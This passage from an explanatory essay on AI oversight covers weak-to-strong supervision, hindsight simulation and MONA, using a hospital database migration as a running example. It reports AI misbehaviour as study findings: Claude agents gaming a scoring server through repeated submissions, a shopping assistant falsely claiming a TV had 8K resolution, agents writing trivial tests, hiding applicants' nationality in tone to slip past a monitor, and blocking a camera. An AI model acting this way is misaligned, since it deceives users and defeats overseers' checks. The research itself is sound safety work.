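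A second test is to show the hacked outputs to judges that took no part in training. If a judge fails because the policy has become more capable than it, a judge that is still more capable than the policy should reject the same outputs. Existing results are mixed. Wang gave a Llama judge some of the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges partly fooled it. Liu and colleagues' policy fooled much more capable judges. Such a test should include judges from several developers, since models from one family may share their mistakes.

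A third test is to replace the judge during training. Developers who accept the gap explanation would bring in a more capable judge each time the policy improves. That might work for another reason, however, because a new judge has different blind spots and the policy has to start searching again. Gao and colleagues' curve predicts a benefit from replacement alone. If developers split the same amount of training into *k* stages and train a fresh reward model of the same size for each stage, the true score rises by

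$$\beta\, d \log k$$

assuming that *α* and *β* stay the same from stage to stage. An experiment would therefore need one group of runs in which each new judge is more capable than the last, and another in which each new judge is different but no better. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from replacing the judge rather than from closing the gap.

All of these tests need a way to tell good outputs from bad ones without the judge. For the hospital's migration plans, pharmacists and nurses could grade a sample at intervals during training and compare their grades with the judge's. They would need plenty of time for each plan. In Wen and colleagues' study, people who had three minutes per question accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers about the passages.

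## Weak-to-strong supervision and what it implies for value judgments

The judges in those training experiments had to recognise good work, because the policy learned only from what they accepted. A weak supervisor could have an easier job if the stronger model can already do the task and only has to learn which of its abilities people want it to use.

Suppose a large language model has been trained on thousands of accounts of database migrations. It can write a plan as a careful engineer would or as a salesman would, and its training doesn't favor the engineer. A weak judge then labels 500 plans as good or bad and gets 150 of them wrong. The model learns almost nothing about databases from these labels. However, the labels may match whether a plan is sound much better than they match whether it is persuasive or long, and that could be enough to get the model to use its ability to write sound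 plans.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have a good idea of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, training on weak labels might produce reward models and safety classifiers that are better than human evaluators, and developers could use those to train other systems. The weak supervisor would then help make a strong judge instead of judging the policy directly.

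### The performance gap recovered

The experiment needs three trained models. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, meaning that they continue its training on one specific task, and have it label a fresh set of examples. These weak labels contain the small model's mistakes. They then fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done, which gives the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

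$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of a test right, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. A student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, but it may still be bad at the task if the ceiling is low. The 45 percent that Kenton and colleagues' critic recovered isn't comparable to a PGR, because their baseline was a policy trained with the judge alone.

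Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in the computing power used for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

| Task family | What a label settles | PGR from plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Whether an answer or statement is right | Above 0.2 even for very large gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
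| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Which of two replies a person preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, which is surprising because they were trained only to copy their supervisors' labels. But they gained least on reward modelling, the task family closest to judging. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question. One clue is that the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 when they first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, ignoring which reply people had preferred. Perhaps the student did not represent preferences between replies prominently enough to learn them well from weak labels.

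Four of the 22 language benchmarks come from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. In one, the model decides whether an excuse for not doing something is valid. These benchmarks would be better evidence about value judgments than chat preferences, which also depend on style and accuracy. But the paper's plots label the benchmarks with numbers instead of names, so readers can't tell from them how the models did on the moral questions.

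Some changes to training helped a great deal. The most successful was an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the weak label with the student's best guess. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student leans towards "no". If the student's guess has a weight of 0.75, the training target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.18, which is still close to the student's answer. On the language benchmarks, the loss raised the PGR for the smallest supervisor and largest student from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

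Another method is to train a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the previous model. It improved results on chess but not on reward modelling.

### Why the pattern of mistakes matters

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models outperformed their supervisors partly because they copied them imperfectly. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. On reward modelling, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

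To test whether the kind of mistake matters, the researchers flipped some correct labels, always matching the small model's error rate. They flipped labels at random in one version and on the longest questions in another. Students trained on the two sets performed very differently. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so a student with enough data can ignore them, but it can easily learn the rule that long questions get the wrong answer.

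In the most extreme version, the researchers made the weak labels trivial to copy by adding text to each question that gave the label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to about 0.05.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain when a student model will correct its teacher's mistakes. In their example, the teacher labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any review containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. The mistakes are harder to copy for a student that represents what sentences mean, because a review such as "an incredible waste of time" resembles many negative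 reviews that the teacher labelled correctly.

The theory makes this precise with a condition called expansion, which requires the wrongly labelled examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose the teacher labels 100 negative reviews and gets 20 wrong. Expansion with a factor of 0.5 means that if a large enough group contains some share of the mistakes, its neighbours include more than half that share of the correctly labelled reviews. If a student copied 10 mistakes, half of the total, their neighbours would include more than a quarter of the 80 correctly labelled reviews, which is more than 20. A student that gives similar reviews the same label would then contradict the teacher on more than 20 reviews to agree with it on 10. Training to match the teacher therefore pushes the student to get those 10 right.

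The argument fails if the teacher's mistakes are similar to one another. If a judge wrongly approves 150 plans of many different kinds, the plans most like each one will have correct labels. But if it wrongly approves every plan that endangers prescriptions from before 2005, the plans most like each mistake are also mislabelled, and the student can copy the mistake without contradicting their labels.

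Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, follow the process through training in a simplified model of image recognition. Some pictures of a dog show only its face, which is easy to learn, some show only its tail, which is harder, and some show both. The weak model can't learn to use tails, so it does no better than chance on pictures that show only a tail. The student can learn about tails from the pictures that show both, because the weak model labels most of those correctly by the face.

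Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student can reach almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with some of the weak labels. In their simulations, training the student until it fit every weak label brought its error rate back up to nearly the weak model's. Finding the best point to stop requires correct labels, as it does when training against a judge. On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues recovered about 0.10 more of the gap when they used correct labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop.

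### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

If the pattern of mistakes matters so much, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that are linear in the labels, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed model. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, *e*∥, and a part that it cannot, *e*⊥. In the simplest case the average squared errors are

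$$\text{supervisor} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$$

where *A* is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. The student inherits all of *e*∥ and none of *e*⊥, so it beats its supervisor when ‖*e*⊥‖² is greater than *A*.

In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. This could happen if *A* is 2 and each group's error consists of a part worth 4 and a part worth 1. The student's error would then be 3 if it inherits the smaller part and 6 if it inherits the larger.

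A developer cannot tell which case they are in by comparing the supervisors with one another. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without correct labels. Training on the same supervisor leaves the student's squared error 3 lower than the supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ, but not an error that all of them share. This is a problem for anyone who combines several language-model judges and treats agreement as a sign of quality.

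Some correct labels are therefore necessary, though perhaps not many. To decide how much weight to give each of *m* supervisors, a developer has to estimate at most *m* − 1 unknown numbers, however large the student is. These results assume a linear student and squared error, and all the experiments are synthetic. Li and Cai leave open how often a supervisor's accuracy fails to predict its usefulness in practice. Burns and colleagues' results with flipped labels suggest that this can happen in language models too, although those labels were artificial.

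### Nine Claude agents and a score of 0.97

Because PGR is a single number that a program can compute, researchers can have AI agents search for better methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this with Claude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred.

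Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to begin. The agents shared findings on a forum, exchanged code and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97. Without the separate suggestions, the agents settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

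The student trained by the best method was nearly as good as the same model trained on people's actual preferences. This is a large improvement on the type of task where Burns and colleagues recovered the least of the performance gap, though it came from far smaller models and different data.

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test set also guided their search. Some trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest model. Others extracted correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers found that limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten across hundreds of hours. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries. But the agents also kept developing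 whatever happened to score well on that particular test, and disqualification can't remove this subtler bias.

On the maths and code sets, the agents also found ways to avoid using the weak supervisor. The most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so an agent could label solutions by counting how often each answer appeared. For code, agents wrote and ran tests. They also grouped solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more errors. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The maths and code shortcuts kept working on the harder problems set aside for testing, so testing on unfamiliar data from the same field did not expose them.

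For this reason, the researchers developed methods on the chat data and used maths and code only to check whether they transferred. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result for code. Another top method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

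### How one of the methods works

One method treats each weak label as evidence and estimates how much to trust it. It is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique for estimating hidden quantities, which here are the correct labels. The method reached 0.78 on the chat data.

1. The untrained student compares the two replies, A and B, under several differently worded prompts and in both orders. Its average leaning becomes a starting probability that A is better.
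2. For each pair, the method records how confident the weak supervisor was, how strongly the student leaned, how much that leaning varied between prompts, and whether the two models agreed.
3. It uses these features to estimate the supervisor's error rates for that kind of pair. It has no correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that make the weak labels it has observed most probable.
4. Bayes' rule combines the starting probability with the weak label to give a new probability for each pair.
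5. The student trains on these probabilities. Its improved opinions then replace the starting ones, and the method repeats the estimate and the training twice.

Suppose the student's starting probability for A is 0.8, but the supervisor chose B. If, on pairs like this one, the supervisor chooses B 40 percent of the time when A is better and 70 percent of the time when B is better, the probability that A is better becomes

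$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.70$$

The student therefore trains on a label that still favours A. If the supervisor were more reliable, choosing B 10 percent of the time when A is better and 90 percent of the time when B is better, the result would be about 0.31 and the student would train towards B.

The researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of preferences about helpfulness. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within noise. Anthropic's summary says the researchers used the most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the method above, which did not score highest. The weak point was the starting probabilities, because the untrained model barely favored either answer on the production data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model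 knew because they asked only for a one-letter answer. One trial isn't enough to tell whether the higher-scoring methods would work at that scale.

### Weak critics instead of weak judges

A supervisor that cannot tell whether a plan is good may still give useful feedback on it. For example, a nurse who doesn't understand databases can ask what will happen to the allergy notes, and a capable model may be able to address the issue once somebody raises it.

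In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On sixty problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the weak model alone got 40 percent right and the strong model alone got 72 percent. With the weak model's criticism, the strong model got 75 percent, or two more problems.

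The gains were larger on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the share of tasks that the strong model completed in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 78 to 91 percent. However, most of this gain may have come from the chance to revise, because the figure was still 88 percent when the researchers reused criticisms that had turned right answers into wrong ones, where they could find any. The content of the criticism did matter on a set of difficult science questions, where the same figure rose from 84 to 90 percent with ordinary criticism but was 83 percent with misleading criticism.

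Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic. For each useful criticism, they trained the model to give each next word, without seeing the criticism, the same probability it gave when it could see it. At its best checkpoint, the model's average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent on IFEval and from 38.2 to 42.7 percent on 121 held-out science questions. Its accuracy on the science questions fell back to 39.3 percent by the end of training.

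The training also used correct answers to filter the weak critic's criticisms, keeping one only if it was relevant and the revised answer was right. For a migration plan, there would be no correct answer to check against, so the model would learn from misleading criticism too.

### From weak labels to values

Barnett's argument for using a language model as a value function required the model to be about as good as humans at telling good outcomes from bad ones. Weak-to-strong supervision suggests that a judge that makes many mistakes could be enough, provided that the stronger model already represents what people value and that the judge's verdicts match that representation better than any other the model has.

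There is good reason to expect weak-to-strong supervision to work better for values than for some other abilities. Burns and colleagues worry that their results are too optimistic because the strong models had probably seen similar tasks in pretraining, whereas superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text. But the training data describe at length what people value and how thoughtful people judge outcomes, in novels, court judgments, complaints and advice columns.

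Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that training on weak labels can make the right category easier to find in a strong model's internal activations. They trained simple classifiers on these activations, using correct labels from a selection of the language benchmarks, and the classifiers scored 72 percent on average. When they fine-tuned the models on weak labels before training the classifiers in the same way, the average rose to 78 percent. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82 percent. The weak labels had evidently brought the models' internal representations closer to the truth than to the supervisor's mistakes, and a small number of careful human verdicts might then have been enough to identify the right category from them.

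The factual half of a verdict is harder. Whether the old prescriptions will load may depend on knowledge that the strong model gained by working in the database and that no text describes. Burns and colleagues have one encouraging result on such knowledge, from image recognition. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy, to label pictures for a newer model pretrained without labels. The newer model reached 64.2 percent, against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of about 0.42.

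### The model may learn what the judge would approve

A strong model can represent both the quality of the plans and the judge's opinions of them. In the example of the 500 plans, "this plan is sound" matches 350 of the judge's verdicts, while "this judge would approve the plan" matches all 500. Collecting 5,000 verdicts would widen the difference from 150 to 1,500. If the model learns soundness anyway, it does so because soundness was more prominent to begin with and training stopped early enough.

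This is the human simulator from "Eliciting latent knowledge", and Burns and colleagues expect it to be a bigger problem in future than in their experiments, because later models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, whereas nobody had trained their students to predict what smaller models say. The experiment that added the weak label to the question shows what can happen when imitation is easy, though it is an extreme case because a real model would have to predict the judge's verdict. A student from the same developer as its judge, with similar training data, may find that fairly easy too.

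Imitating a weaker judge does less harm on questions of value than on questions of fact. A model that predicts a nurse's considered answer about whether a late dose is worse than a wrong one has learned more or less what the hospital wanted. But predicting the answer of a judge that has never seen the database is useless for finding out whether a migration will work. Verdicts on whole plans depend on both kinds of question, so a model trained on them may learn the judge's ignorance along with its values.

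Methods that let the student overrule its supervisor reduce imitation, but they depend on the student's initial judgments being good. In the chat experiments, those judgments helped because they were already fairly close to people's preferences. The same methods would let a student with strange preferences overrule a correct supervisor.

### Mistakes on hard cases

Burns and colleagues tested how well models generalize from easy cases by training them on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on the test as a whole, but on the hard puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language benchmarks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. The evidence on whether models that learn from easy cases also do well on hard ones is therefore mixed, even when every label is correct.

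Mistakes on hard value judgments are also likely to follow a pattern. A judge may consistently give too little weight to people whom the plan doesn't mention, such as patients at another clinic that reads the same records. Every plan that harms them gets the wrong label, so no correct verdicts on similar plans contradict the mistakes. In Li and Cai's terms, the student can also represent this error, since "ignores people who aren't mentioned" is a simple rule for a capable model, and a student that can represent an error inherits all of it.

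Developers could avoid some of this by asking the judge only about comparisons it handles well, such as whether a confused ward is worse than a wrong dose, and leaving the strong model to apply the same values to complicated plans. That would keep the judge's ignorance of databases out of the labels. But it depends entirely on the strong model generalizing from easy cases to hard ones, and that kind of generalization failed for chess.

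### Where people disagree, there is no ceiling

Calculating performance gap recovered (PGR) requires correct labels to train the ceiling model and to run the final test. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody will have these labels for tasks that people cannot evaluate, and they use them only for the experiment. For value judgments, correct labels may be missing even when everybody understands the case.

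Suppose the hospital's nurses and its administrators each label the same migration plans. The weak supervisor agrees with each group 60 percent of the time, and a model trained on either group's labels agrees with that group 85 percent of the time. If the student agrees with the nurses on 75 percent of the plans and with the administrators on 65 percent, its PGR is 15/25 = 0.6 by the nurses' standard and 5/25 = 0.2 by the administrators'. A developer who wanted a higher score could improve the student by one standard and make it worse by the other. A majority vote would give a single PGR, but it would depend on how many of each group voted.

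The chat experiments had a mild form of this problem. The 0.97 figure measures agreement with the people who labelled those pairs of replies. That is a reasonable target for a chat assistant, but a model could reach that level of agreement and still handle a dispute between wards badly.

Researchers can restrict the measurement to cases on which nearly everyone agrees. This gives them a ceiling and would show whether a student had learned something very unlike human values. But a weak judge also gets most of those cases right, which leaves little gap between the judge and the ceiling for the student to recover.

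Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train automated researchers to evaluate "fuzzier" tasks, which have no clear measure of success. Such a method would first have to be validated on tasks that do have one, and the trial on code shows that a method can do well on two kinds of task and worsen performance on a third.

For the hospital, the closest substitute for correct labels would be the verdicts of a mixed panel with plenty of time and the chance to question the engineers. If Li and Cai's result carries over to language models, the panel might need to judge only a modest number of plans to show which supervisors to trust. The PGR would then measure how closely the student agreed with that panel, so a panel with more pharmacists might produce a different score.

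## Judging actions before their consequences arrive

However much time the pharmacists have to grade the hospital's migration plans, they have to finish before anyone knows how the migration turned out. Suppose the one-night plan drops the notes in which doctors recorded allergies. The wards notice nothing in the first week. Five months later, a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose old record warned against it. That harm could not affect a judge's verdict given on the Friday after the migration.

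The evaluation window is the period whose events a judge can observe before giving a verdict. For a plan, the window closes before anything has happened. For a finished job, it may include the agent's log and a trial run, and a developer could keep it open for a month. Better logging would help a judge catch events inside the window that an incomplete log leaves out, but it can't record harm that hasn't happened yet.

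Even a weak policy's actions have late effects, but a more capable policy's actions are harder to judge early because they can work through longer chains of consequences. A judge that followed each link correctly 98 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, would follow a ten-link chain correctly 82 percent of the time and a hundred-link chain 13 percent of the time.

The policy may also find steps that no judge would have thought of. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that played the champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, so training had rewarded the right thing. In a hospital's database, a baffling step might be brilliant, or it might do harm that the reward failed to capture.

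Training then favours actions whose harms appear late. An agent that moves 900 awkward records into a folder marked "for later review" has no visible problems in its first week and scores well. It doesn't have to intend to hide anything, because training reinforces whatever scored well that week.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

One remedy is to simulate what happens next and show it to the evaluator before asking for a verdict. Liang and colleagues call this Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). They compare two ways of valuing an interaction between a person and an AI assistant:

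$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here *z* is the person's state of mind after the conversation, *s* is the state of the world, and *EU*(*s*, *z*) is how well things are expected to go for the person afterward. The two formulas differ only in where *s* comes from. In the foresight value, it comes from the person's beliefs, *b*(*z*), which the assistant has just influenced, and in the hindsight value, it comes from a world model, *P*<sup>W</sup>. The person's beliefs still matter in the hindsight value because they determine what the person does. A customer who believes that a television has 8K resolution will buy it, but the formula takes the television's resolution from the world model.

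The main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature and can choose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant can see the full product table. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

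In one case the customer wanted 8K resolution. Option A had it for $1,860, and option C had it for $1,438. Option B cost $1,010 and had no resolution listed. Buying C scores 1, buying A scores about 0.77 (1,438/1,860), and buying B scores −1. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought it.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customers and gave the feedback by choosing which of two shops had provided more satisfactory service. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter assistant. The satisfaction scale runs from −1 to 1.

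| When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average true utility of −0.71 means at least about 71 percent of customers bought something unsuitable. Although the judge was ten times the size of the policy, it rewarded the deception because it scored each purchase before seeing what the customer had bought.

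Hindsight reversed the decline in utility, but the assistant still averaged only 0.18. A customer who leaves the shop without buying anything scores 0, so this is only a little better than having no assistant.

People responded in much the same way. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants to shop with an eight-billion-parameter assistant trained with either immediate feedback or hindsight. The two groups were about equally satisfied at first, with average ratings of 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65 for immediate feedback but was nearly unchanged for hindsight, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return their purchase, was 64 percent for immediate feedback and 23 percent for hindsight.

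Hindsight shows an evaluator what happened, but choosing between actions also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only A, so the customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain. The shop's utility rule scores that purchase 0.81 instead of 1. The researchers call this a failure of partial hindsight, in which the customer learns about the chosen product but not the others. Showing the customer every product helps in a shop with three dishwashers, but a hospital would need to simulate every plan it turned down.

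The simulated future also has to be long enough. If each day is worth between 0 and 1 and each later day counts for γ times the day before, judging two policies by their first *N* days can misstate the difference between them by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

If γ is 0.9, all future days together are worth at most 10, and an estimate of the difference from a 30-day window can be off by about 0.4. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the maximum worth to 100 and the possible error to 73. The guarantee is therefore strong only for someone who gives little weight to next year, and how much weight to give it is a value judgment.

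### When the policy's own model runs the simulation

The last row of the table supports the claim that the simulation can come from the policy's own model. A developer would then not need to find an independent predictor nearly as capable as the policy. Liang and colleagues argue that the model may be wrong about the world, but its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by making a false claim. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger one but still produced positive utility.

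The shop was an easy place to test this. Each purchase depended on whether the product had the feature, which the product table already listed, so no one had to predict a long chain of events. The researchers also generated the feedback before they fine-tuned the assistant, so the simulator did not change as the policy learned. If a developer used one network as both simulator and policy and kept updating it, training could change the simulations along with the plans.

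Showing the simulator only the agent's commands stops the agent from persuading it to make a favourable forecast, but training would still favour commands that exploit the simulator's existing errors. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that two-digit years will convert correctly during a migration, the agent will write plans that rely on that conversion, and the simulation will show those plans working.

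Simulation can also easily miss rare failures. If a one-night migration fails 3 percent of the time and an accurate simulator runs it twenty times, there is a 54 percent chance that all twenty runs succeed.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues take almost the opposite approach, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). An overseer, either a person or a language-model judge, rates each step by how useful it looks for the future, and the agent gets no credit for what happens later.

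Judging actions before their consequences arrive is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps. Suppose the hospital's agent writes an acceptance test on Monday and carries out the migration on Friday, and its final score depends on passing the test. An easy test earns little reward on Monday but makes the migration more likely to pass on Friday. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits Monday's action with Friday's reward, so the agent learns to write easy tests, even if reviewers see nothing wrong with Monday's work.

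At step *i*, ordinary training and MONA maximise different quantities:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}$$

In ordinary training, the rewards from every later step count towards the current one. In MONA, *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward for the step and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer and so get its approval.

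Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments designed to encourage cheating. Both methods used the same rewards, so any difference between them came from whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did much better on held-out tests of whether the programs worked.

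In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a score of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. MONA scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor that read every summary almost never found a mention of nationality.

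The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, one applicant was Welsh, which meant "accept", and the other was English, which meant "reject". The agent described the Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and warned that the English applicant had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

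The third was a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent can score with two boxes by first blocking the camera with one of them. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to learn to do this. Adding noise to the overseer's foresight made a fully short-sighted agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, there was an intermediate horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

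These results show that removing the incentive to cheat can stop the cheating in settings where researchers knew what the cheat would be, but they do not guarantee this elsewhere. A model may carry habits from earlier training, and MONA only stops the new training from rewarding them.

### What the overseer can and cannot supply

MONA reduces performance because an agent that learns only steps its overseer finds sensible will miss good strategies that look senseless, probably including AlphaGo's strange move. The agent can still outperform its overseer. If the approval for a step is the total reward that an expert would expect to earn after taking it, an agent that always takes the step with the highest approval will earn at least as much as the expert would. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, which they considered too weak and too low-stakes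 to justify the loss in performance.

The method also does not discourage a single bad step that looks good to the overseer. An agent that falsely says someone has verified the backup earns approval at once, so it still has a reason to say it. Developers have to divide the work into steps that the overseer can assess, and "switch off the old database" may be too large a step even though it is a single command.

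Developers can build the approval in several ways. The paper ranks them roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides what a step is worth | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the step would help if the overseer finished the job | The agent can't use strategies that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The overseer rejects good steps whose use it can't see |
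| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may correctly forecast a high score that comes from cheating |
| Finishes the job itself in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing the cheat |
| Lets the agent finish the job in a simulator | The agent can learn any cheat that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the job in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

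The experiments described so far used the method in the second row. When the researchers tried a method close to the one in the fourth, the cheating returned. They gave each loan summary to a frozen model, let it make the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the rewarded decision.

Hindsight simulation also resembles the fourth row, since a simulated customer acts on the advice and the result determines the feedback. The dishwasher case fits the description well, because the assistant steered the customer towards a purchase that would look fine afterwards.

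The grid experiment started from a perfect overseer and added noise, so the most important practical question is whether a language-model judge can supply the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, trained small classifiers to supply it instead. In data released with the original work, agents trained with perfect approval showed the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent of cases and never cheated. The agent trained with the best learned overseer also never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9 percent of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly had not learned to do anything. Because an agent that can't do the task can't cheat at it, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

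### Choosing between the two remedies

Hindsight is the better choice when the main danger is a single persuasive output, the consequences come soon, and the simulator has the facts that determine them. An assistant that recommends infusion pumps to ward managers meets these conditions. Without hindsight, the judge would reward enthusiasm, but a simulator with the pumps' specifications could show whether the chosen pump suited the ward. MONA would help little because the whole sales pitch is a single step.

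Judging actions by foresight is the better choice when an agent acts many times and can influence how its later steps are scored, as the migration agent does when it writes its own acceptance test. A pharmacist who has no idea how to move a database can still tell in advance that a test with ten identical modern prescriptions is useless. Foresight also suits work in which an ordinary good plan is enough, such as moving a hospital's prescription records, which rarely requires a strategy that no engineer can follow.

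Farquhar and colleagues would go further and use foresight for future superhuman systems in general, leaving persuasive single outputs to other methods such as scalable oversight. The hospital would still be at risk from what the overseer doesn't know, because an overseer who puts the risk of a one-night migration at 0.5 percent will approve every step towards it. A simulator with a better estimate would catch this, so the choice between overseer and simulator also depends on which forecasts better.

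Without breaking MONA's rules, the hospital could train the overseer on the results of migrations that other people or systems had carried out. Training it on this agent's own results would be riskier. If the damage from the agent's plans stayed hidden for a year, the overseer would learn from a year of apparent successes to approve more plans like them.

### What an early sign can hide

A developer could also wait a little longer and judge an action by early signs of its consequences. Medical researchers have long done this, because waiting for patients to die takes years and they would rather measure something that changes in weeks.

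After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and doctors regarded these as a warning of sudden death. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a trial, known as CAST, that tested whether suppressing the extra beats with drugs would improve survival. CAST enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then gave them either the drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

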